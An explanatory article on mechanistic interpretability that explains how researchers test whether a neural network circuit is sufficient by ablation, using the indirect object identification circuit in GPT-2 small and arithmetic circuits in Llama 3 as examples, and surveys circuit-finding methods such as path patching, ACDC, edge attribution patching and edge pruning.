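# Verifying by ablation that a neural network circuit is sufficient, and reporting the test reproducibly

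## Circuits, ablation and what sufficiency means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. One of its central ideas is the circuit, a small set of the network's parts that researchers think produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually test this by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. If nearly all of it remains, they call the circuit sufficient.

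Ablating a part of a neural network means disabling it by replacing its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, with a value that does not carry the information under study. The replacement can be zeros, an average over many inputs, or the part's activation on a different input. The rest of the network then runs as usual, without retraining, so any behaviour that survives must come from the parts left alone or from information that leaked in through the replacement values. The risk of such leakage is real and depends on how the researcher picks those values.

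### The network as a graph

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector for each token position, updating it layer by layer. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back into it, so the stream after layer $\ell$ is just a sum:

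$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding of the input text, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the sum in this form, which omits the normalisation step that rescales the stream before it enters each component.

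Components change the stream only by adding to it, so the input to any component contains the output of every earlier one. This makes it natural to draw the model as a computation graph, where the nodes are the components and an edge is the path by which one component's output enters another's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used in much of this research.

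The total of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small follows from its architecture. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Together with the input embedding and the final output, these 144 heads and 12 MLPs make up the 158 nodes that *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) also lists. An attention head uses its input in three ways. It matches a query from the current position against keys from each position to determine where to attend, and it copies information from those positions as values. Researchers usually treat the query, key and value inputs as three separate edges, because an earlier component may affect where a head attends without affecting what it copies. A head in the last layer can read from the embedding, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs, so it has 3 × 144 = 432 incoming edges. Over all the heads this comes to 31,320. The MLPs add 1,014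 and the output node 157.

Only some of these edges seem to carry much information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested the 28,512 edges from one head to another and found a statistically significant connection on 1,051. The graph becomes much larger when each component has a separate node at every token position, as in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). GPT-2 small then has nearly 600,000 edges on prompts of about a dozen words. Llama-3-8B, a larger model, has more than 25 million.

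A circuit is a set of nodes or edges that the researcher picks from this graph, and its complement is the rest of the graph.

### Indirect object identification

The circuit that researchers have re-examined most often comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

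To isolate what the model does with the names, Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with a counterpart that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". They call the distribution of such sentences ABC. No name occurs twice in them, so no single name is the right answer. The first prompt is the clean one, which elicits the behaviour, and the second is the corrupted one, a matched prompt in which the decisive information is different. (Other researchers corrupt less. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name.)

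The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw value a model gives to a possible next token before it converts these values into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 IOI prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its probability averaged only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words.

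A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out something close to this procedure. In the example sentence, previous token heads at the word "went" record that the word before it was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" use that record to locate the first one. Duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) pick up the signal that "John" is a repeat and steer the attention of the three name mover heads away from it. The name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

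The last two groups are two negative name mover heads and eight backup name mover heads. The negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident, which would avoid a high loss when its prediction is wrong. The backup heads normally do not move the correct name to the output, but they start doing so if someone ablates the regular name movers.

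Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over ABC prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The circuit's 26 heads, each counted only at the token position where it acts, make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

### What the claim of sufficiency says

"These 26 heads are sufficient for IOI" is shorthand for the claim that, on a given distribution of prompts and with the other heads ablated in a given way, the circuit's output matches the full model's to a given degree on a given metric. Changing any of these conditions changes the claim, and the new claim may be false even if the original was true.

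Wang and colleagues' 87%, for instance, should not be read as covering every prompt they wrote. On sentences in which both names occur twice, GPT-2 small itself preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, and they regard the mechanism at work there as beyond their analysis.

The choice of ablation matters in at least two ways. First, the replacement values came from ABC prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name. An average over IOI prompts would still carry that repetition and give the circuit part of the answer. Second, the experiment ablated only attention heads and left all 12 MLP layers running. GPT-2 small can't do the task when every MLP after the first is ablated, so the experiment supports the sufficiency of 26 heads together with the MLPs.

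A logit difference compares only two names, so a circuit could keep the full 3.56 between "Mary" and "John" while giving "the" a much higher logit than either.

Recent papers tend to make this relativity explicit in their notation or definitions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) writes a circuit under test as $M_{S,a}$, where $S$ is the set of retained components and $a$ is the kind of ablation, so one cannot write down the circuit's performance without specifying the ablation. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which runs sufficiency tests on simulated nervous systems built from a fly's wiring diagram, states its claims relative to the simulator, the intervention, the behaviour scored, the time horizon, the inputs, the measure of cost and the search budget.

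The whole network passes every sufficiency test, whatever the ablation or metric, because its complement is empty and there is nothing to ablate. Sufficiency is therefore informative only when the circuit is small, and a score means little without the circuit's size. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance. Size also limits which analyses are possible afterwards. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit can be tested, whereas a 400-edge circuit has $2^{400}$ subsets, too many to test.

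### Necessity and explanation

Necessity is the claim that the behaviour fails without the circuit. To test it, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Induction heads illustrate the opposite case, necessity without sufficiency. In small attention-only models, ablating these heads damages the ability to continue a repeated sequence, but Barez and colleagues explain that an induction head cannot do the job alone because it relies on an earlier head to mark which token came before which.

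One can measure sufficiency and necessity on the same circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an 11-neuron circuit behind a model's prediction of the word "eat". With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect. With the circuit set to zero, the score was 0.2, where 0 would mean that the behaviour had gone. So the 11 neurons are nearly sufficient and mostly necessary. These scores are less surprising because the search kept adding neurons until both were good enough, using a single prompt. But 14 of 15 further prompts also yielded a circuit of at most 50 neurons that scored at least 0.95.

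Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

Many authors call a circuit "faithful" only if it is both necessary and sufficient, but Hanna and colleagues use the word for sufficiency alone. The score from a sufficiency test measures faithfulness in this narrower sense. "Sufficient" also has a weaker sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers intervene on a few components and the output changes. Such an intervention is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but this does not show that the components could produce the behaviour with everything else ablated, or that no other set of components would serve as well.

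Showing that a circuit is sufficient does not explain how it works. A list of 26 heads with a score of 87% identifies where to look, but the circuit would be just as sufficient if nobody knew what the heads did. The evidence about their roles came from different experiments. To support the claim that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the model's top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had no such account for other parts of the model, and say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or what the MLPs contribute.

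### Circuit research in late 2026

Sufficiency tests are still a standard tool. Researchers who design automatic circuit-finding methods compare them by the faithfulness of the circuits they find, and MIB, a public benchmark, aggregates these scores across tasks. The methods have also been used beyond GPT-2 small. *ApproxBrain* applies them to a simulated fly, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies them to models that control robots.

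Two of the best-known industrial interpretability teams have shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a pivot to problems where progress is easier to measure. The group includes Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper. They were disappointed with what complete reverse-engineering had achieved, including their own work on it, and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents. They still think reverse-engineering is worth pursuing as one approach among several. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team historically aimed mainly for a full understanding of neural network mechanisms, but has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety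 immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning does not reveal.

When researchers disable a component, others may compensate, as the backup name movers do. Nanda and colleagues on the DeepMind team give this self-repair as one of their reasons, concluding that it keeps causal interventions from giving clean information. It affects necessity tests most. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which on its face would suggest that the name movers hardly matter. In a sufficiency test, components outside the circuit cannot compensate because the researcher has fixed their activations in advance, but heads inside the circuit still can. A candidate circuit that left out the name movers and included their backups might well score highly, even though the name movers normally do that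 work in the full model.

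## Specifying the circuit's inputs, outputs and components

A sufficiency claim depends on the prompts, metric and ablation used, so it is best to choose them before running the test. Otherwise, experimenters can pick whichever combination gives the best score.

Two studies of arithmetic in Meta's Llama 3 models show how much is left open when specifying a circuit. Both study neurons, the hidden units of an MLP layer. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that many neurons in the middle and late layers respond to simple numerical patterns. One is highly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The correct answer gets the highest logit because the contributions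 of many such neurons add up. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the model uses the same neurons when the problem appears as an equation, as Python code or as a word problem.

### The prompts

A test needs a specific set of prompts, which names like "IOI" and "arithmetic" don't define. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling them with random places, objects and single-token names. The two names in the first clause can come in either order, so "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the version with "Mary and John" are both IOI prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the circuit scores systematically higher when the repeated name comes first. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses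 only a template in which it comes second, so its IOI results concern a narrower behaviour than the original 87% measured.

Restricting answers to single tokens simplifies scoring, because each answer is one prediction, but it also narrows the claim. Llama 3 has a single token for every integer up to 999, and both arithmetic studies use only problems whose answers stay within roughly that range, so it is unclear whether their circuits can handle 700 + 600. Nikankin and colleagues also left worked examples out of their prompts, because a circuit found with them might include components that read the examples and do no arithmetic.

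Researchers also have to decide whether to keep prompts that the model gets wrong. Both arithmetic studies drop them. Nikankin and colleagues do so to reduce noise and to ensure that the circuit contains only components responsible for correct answers, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the model succeeds. But the filter can remove most of the problems. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the three models that Naganna and colleagues studied, solves only 528 of their 2,520 multiplication problems (21%) when they are written as equations, but 1,846 (73%) when they are written as Python code. A "multiplication circuit" found on this model's equations is therefore a circuit for only the fifth of the problems that the model solves, and the set of problems changes with the format. The filter would hardly matter for IOI, because GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name. Wang and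 colleagues averaged over all the sentences they generated.

### The scored output

A language model makes a prediction at every token position, over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but researchers score only a small part of this output when they test a circuit. The table shows which part they scored in four tasks. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first. In Acronym, it has to produce the letters of a three-letter acronym.

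| Task | Scored position | Right answer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (Wang and colleagues) | Final token | The name that occurs once | The name that occurs twice |
| Greater-Than (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*) | Final token | Any two-digit ending above the starting one | The other two-digit endings |
| Acronym (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*) | Each of the three letters | The correct letter | The other 25 letters |
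| Arithmetic (Naganna and colleagues) | Final token | The correct number | The highest logit in the vocabulary |

In the Acronym task, the researcher supplies the correct earlier letters before scoring the next one, so a mistake on the first letter does not affect later ones. The claim is weaker than it sounds because the circuit never has to spell a whole acronym unaided.

The arithmetic score is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. It equals 1 whenever the model's top answer is correct, so the full model scores 1 on every prompt that passes the filter. Unlike the logit difference between two names, this score would also fall if an unrelated word's logit rose above the correct answer's.

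The target can be either the correct answer or the full model's answer. These are the same if the researcher removes the examples the model gets wrong. On an unfiltered set, a circuit that gets more answers right than the full model would score well against the correct answers but badly against the model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses the model's own answer, mistakes included, for every task except Greater-Than, where any later year counts.

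### Heads, features or neurons

Nikankin and colleagues first found a circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama3-8B that scored 0.96 on average over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, where the full model scores 1. They then kept only the most influential neurons in the middle and late MLPs, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score. A single set of heads and MLPs had covered all four operations, but roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so they treated the operations as having four separate circuits at the neuron level.

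Many researchers have regarded neurons as poor units for describing circuits, because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. Some turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has one recognisable meaning. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons and SAE features on subject–verb agreement, where a model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature graph accounted for most of the behaviour, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.

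That comparison is somewhat biased against neuron circuits, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so they added the missing part to the graph as "error nodes". Each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a single neuron. When they removed the residual-stream error nodes, the best score any feature circuit could reach fell sharply.

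Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, closed most of the gap by changing what they called a neuron. An MLP first computes its hidden activations and then mixes them into an output vector as wide as the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of that output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, and their circuits for the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the model applies its nonlinearity to each hidden activation separately, which makes individual activations natural units, unlike coordinates of the mixed output.

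When they also used a better method to rank the neurons, they needed only about 200 for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the behaviour. The model has about 459,000 such neurons at each token position. Circuits of SAE features did no better at the same size, and using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no error terms. However, the tasks are simple and cover only four sentence patterns, with 40 held-out pairs of prompts for each.

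The picture looks quite different in edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. So the same behaviour in the same model has a circuit of 200 neurons or one of 100,000 edges, and calling it "sparse" means little until the researcher says what they are counting. (They also count a neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so 200 nodes may involve fewer than 200 distinct neurons.)

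*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations raised its loss on text by only 2.9%. But the researchers selected the weakest activations separately on each forward pass, so the result suggests that few neurons matter at any one time. It doesn't show that one fixed set of neurons is sufficient for a behaviour.

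### Token positions

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as 26 heads at particular token positions, which is a stronger claim than naming the heads alone. They used five positions that every template shares: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention of the subject, and the final token. A name mover head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the final token, and they ablated it everywhere else. When Miller and colleagues tested this circuit without distinguishing positions, the scores were consistently lower than when they did. They recommend that a circuit specified by position also be tested by position.

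Ignoring positions can also distort the choice of components. An edge may raise the score at one position and lower it at another, so its summed effect is near zero even though both effects are large. An edge with small effects at many positions may also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. Correcting the ranking for cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and correcting it for the accumulation of small effects changed 17.5%. By comparison, rankings by the same method on different samples of prompts differed by less than 4%. On Greater-Than, circuits specified by position reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignored position.

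Positions are comparable across prompts only if the prompts line up. The Greater-Than prompts all have the same number of tokens, but most text is less regular, and even "war" and "Black Plague" differ in length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans such as "subject". The researcher defines the circuit over these spans, then tests it on a prompt by translating each edge between two spans into all the corresponding edges between their tokens. For their three formats, Naganna and colleagues use the simpler method of counting backwards from the final token. This guarantees that the final tokens line up, but a token ten places earlier may play a different role in each word problem.

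### Node lists and edge lists

If a researcher retains a node, every later component receives its real output, but if they retain only some of its edges, the components on the other edges receive a replacement value. Specifying a circuit by its edges therefore makes a stronger claim, that its components are sufficient even when connected only by the listed edges. Two circuits can also have the same nodes but different edges, and ablating whole nodes would not distinguish them.

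Wang and colleagues described connections between the attention heads in their circuit but tested only the heads. Miller and colleagues later ablated every edge outside the circuit, treating each token position separately. On the median prompt, the circuit recovered well over 100% of the full model's logit difference, meaning it separated the two names more strongly than GPT-2 small does. They find this concerning because the edge-level test best represents the original hypothesis.

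Translating a node list into an edge list can require more than copying the edges in the circuit's graph. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Its own test retains nodes, but each circuit also comes with a graph of edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found, when preparing these circuits for an edge-level test, that copying the listed edges can change the computation. In the node-level test, every later component can read a retained node's output, even if the graph lists no edge between them. An edge-level test that retains only the listed edges removes those unlisted contributions.

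To fix this, they kept every edge that leaves a retained node. This turned 30 listed edges into 587 for the largest circuit they used, and 10 into 72 for the smallest. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals at every scored position, with logits that agreed to within $8 \times 10^{-13}$. They left out one InterpBench circuit, for a version of IOI, because they could not resolve its conversion. Presumably many of the 587 edges have no effect on the output, since they lead into components whose own outputs the test replaces. The count is still the correct size of the circuit tested, but it would be a mistake to treat every edge as a meaningful connection.

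Some researchers make the opposite error of converting a node list into an edge list by keeping every edge between two important nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that two nodes can each be important even if the edge between them is not.

### Components left running

Very few tests ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs, layer norms (the normalisation steps) and embeddings running. Marks and colleagues left everything before layer 2 running, because components in the first layers tend to handle specific words, and the held-out prompts contained some words that were not in the prompts used to find the circuit. A component left running recomputes its output from whatever input it receives, so it can still pass information along.

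This does no harm if the claim mentions it and the scale of the score takes it into account. The study by Naganna and colleagues shows what happens when the scale does not. Their faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{n_{\text{circuit}} - n_{\text{floor}}}{n_{\text{full}} - n_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $n$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. For $n_{\text{circuit}}$ they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation, but only from layer 16 onwards. All attention heads, and all MLP neurons in the earlier layers, ran as usual. For $n_{\text{floor}}$ they replaced all attention heads and all MLP neurons in the whole model.

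Even if the circuit contains no neurons, the heads can still carry the two operands to the final token, the early MLPs can still process them, and heads in the later layers can write their results directly into the residual stream. None of this happens in the floor condition, so the empty set of neurons scores above zero if these components raise the correct number's logit at all relative to the highest logit.

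As an illustration with invented numbers, let the full model be at 1, the floor at 0.5, and the network without late neurons at 0.6. The empty set then scores $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. A set of neurons that brings the network to 0.9 scores 0.8, although the heads and early layers would have earned 0.2 of that by themselves. Measured from the right starting point, the neurons recover 0.3 of a possible 0.4, or 75%. In general, if the empty set scores $F_0$, the corrected score is

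$$F' = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

The correction is small when $F_0$ is 0.2, but when $F_0$ is 0.7 it would lower a reported 0.9 to 0.67. Naganna and colleagues don't give a value for $F_0$ in their text, so it is unclear how much this affects their results.

This problem does not affect the control experiment by Naganna and colleagues, in which they retained random sets of neurons of the same size, with the same heads and early layers running. Their chosen neurons did consistently better, so those neurons do matter more than others, even if the score overstates their contribution. For addition and subtraction, the score came close to the full model's with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. They report this result as holding "within the late-layer MLPs", but their conclusion calls the neurons necessary and sufficient for correct computation, which is more than the experiment can support.

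Nikankin and colleagues avoided the mismatch in their test of heads and whole MLPs. They tested the circuit by ablating every head and MLP outside it, and measured the floor by ablating every head and MLP in the model, so an empty circuit scores exactly zero by construction. In their neuron tests, Arora and colleagues also measured the floor by ablating every node in the graph under test.

It also matters which components the researcher leaves running. The MLPs that Wang and colleagues left alone can't move information about "Mary" to the final position, because only attention heads move information between positions. If every head were ablated, the final position would contain no information about which names the prompt used, and the logit difference should average about zero. The arithmetic study, by contrast, left all the heads running.

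A full statement of a sufficiency claim has to include all of these choices. Here is one for the IOI circuit, with the parts to replace for another circuit in italics:

> The test sentences are generated from 15 IOI templates with random single-token names and include those that GPT-2 small gets wrong. On these sentences, the full model's average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject at the final token is 3.56. A circuit of 26 attention heads, each retained only at its assigned token positions, keeps 87% of that difference when every other head, and every circuit head at its other positions, outputs its average over ABC prompts from the same template. The embeddings, all 12 MLPs and the layer norms run as usual. The claim covers the heads as nodes, not the individual edges between them.

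## Tracing information flow to a candidate circuit

How researchers search for a candidate circuit affects what the test can show, because the search determines which components the candidate can contain. Many searches also optimise the same score that researchers later report as the test result.

### Activation patching

Most searches rely on activation patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular attention head matters for the clean IOI prompt about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt is its ABC counterpart, with three unrelated names. The procedure takes three runs of the model:

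1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one. Later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. Record the logit difference again.

If the logit difference falls a lot, the model relies on that head's output for information about the names. The researcher repeats the third run for every other head and averages the results over many prompt pairs.

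Patching can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this direction a test of sufficiency and the direction in the steps above a test of necessity. But it tests sufficiency only in the weaker sense of whether the patch shifts the output, since every later component still contributes to the output.

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find what information the four S-inhibition heads pass on. The heads' output could steer the name mover heads away from the word "John" wherever it occurs, or away from the position where "John" first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but keeps the repeated name the same. This took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99,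 so the model preferred "John". Changing the names but keeping their positions lowered it only to 2.45, so both signals matter, but position matters more.

### Path patching

Patching a head can affect everything after it, so a large effect may be indirect. The S-inhibition heads, for example, act mostly through the name movers. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change a head's signal only along a chosen route, from a sender (the head) to a receiver (an input of some later component, or the final output). It takes four forward passes:

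1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. The MLPs and layer norms recompute. Store what the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the stored value, and let everything after it recompute. Record the logit difference.

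Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route through them, so the signal can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs at each step. With the final output as the receiver, patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, caused a large drop in the logit difference (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero). Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, which is how they found the negative name movers.

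They then asked what determines where the name movers attend. The values seemed only to copy names, and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to contain much about which name will repeat. So they used the queries at the final token as receivers, and found the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

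Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers and found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads at the second "John". From the induction heads' keys, they traced the signal back to the previous token heads, 4.11 and 2.2. A similar search through the S-inhibition heads' keys found three more heads, whose attention patterns were harder to interpret.

The tracing method affected which components made it into the candidate circuit. Paths could pass through MLPs, but an MLP could never be the sender, so no MLP could enter the circuit. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after ablating the regular ones and repeating the first step. They kept eight heads with effects above 2%, and describe this choice as arbitrary.

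### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full model $G$ as the current circuit $H$ and visits the components from output to input. For each edge $e$ into a component, it replaces the edge's signal with its value from the corrupted prompt and runs the model. It then drops the edge for good if

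$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the reduced model's, averaged over the prompts, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher picks. The edge stays if the divergence rises by $\tau$ or more, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Dropped edges stay corrupted while ACDC tests the rest, so by the end it has run the remaining circuit with every other edge corrupted. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient on the prompts used for the search. But each decision depends on the earlier ones, so if either of two edges is enough without the other, ACDC drops whichever it visits first. Conmy and colleagues found that the visiting order changed the results in one of their experiments.

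On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC had more trouble with IOI. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference looks harmless. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Edge attribution patching

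ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. Scoring every edge separately by activation patching takes even more computation. With 1,000 prompt pairs, GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take more than 32 million passes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for every edge, but limited the experiment to IOI in GPT-2 small because of the computation required.

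Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together. Let $L$ be a loss, such as the logit difference multiplied by −1. Consider an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting this edge changes that input by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the change in loss:

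$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, could therefore score all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. They keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

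The approximation can be poor when $z'_u - z_u$ is large, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching effects in a small model on the Docstring task, which involves completing Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two.

EAP can miss important edges when gradients are zero or close to it. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one name, a small change to its query makes almost no difference, so EAP gives the edge into that query a score near zero. Replacing the query entirely might still move the head's attention elsewhere. EAP also fails for every edge if the loss is KL divergence from the full model. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the unmodified run, so all the gradients are zero.

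Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They average the gradient over $m$ inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts:

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. A gradient that is zero at the clean prompt is usually nonzero somewhere between $x$ and $x'$, so the edge gets a score, and KL divergence can serve as the loss. Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ was enough, which means EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

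The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP missed the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP, which is necessary for the task. It also picked many heads with no incoming edges, which had to be discarded because they received nothing from the clean prompt. EAP-IG avoided both problems. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

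### Learned searches

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a trainable mask $z$ between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

$$z\, y + (1 - z)\, \tilde{y}$$

where $y$ is the sending component's current output and $\tilde{y}$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes the number of retained edges towards a target. At the end they round each mask to 0 or 1. Unlike EAP, this method takes account of how edges work in combination.

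On a version of IOI with 30 templates, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that were found using 200 examples and contained about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes. ACDC took more than five hours and reached 0.92, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random (0.69). EAP took 21 seconds but reached 3.47.

They also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, on the task of evaluating Boolean expressions. With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges, out of 3.87 million, had an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The pruning used 32 H100 GPUs.

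All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that can prune the graph for many behaviours. EAP-IG first narrows GPT-2 small's graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 of these edges, removes every remaining edge out of one component, or stops. The reward grows as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness is one minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the empty circuit's.

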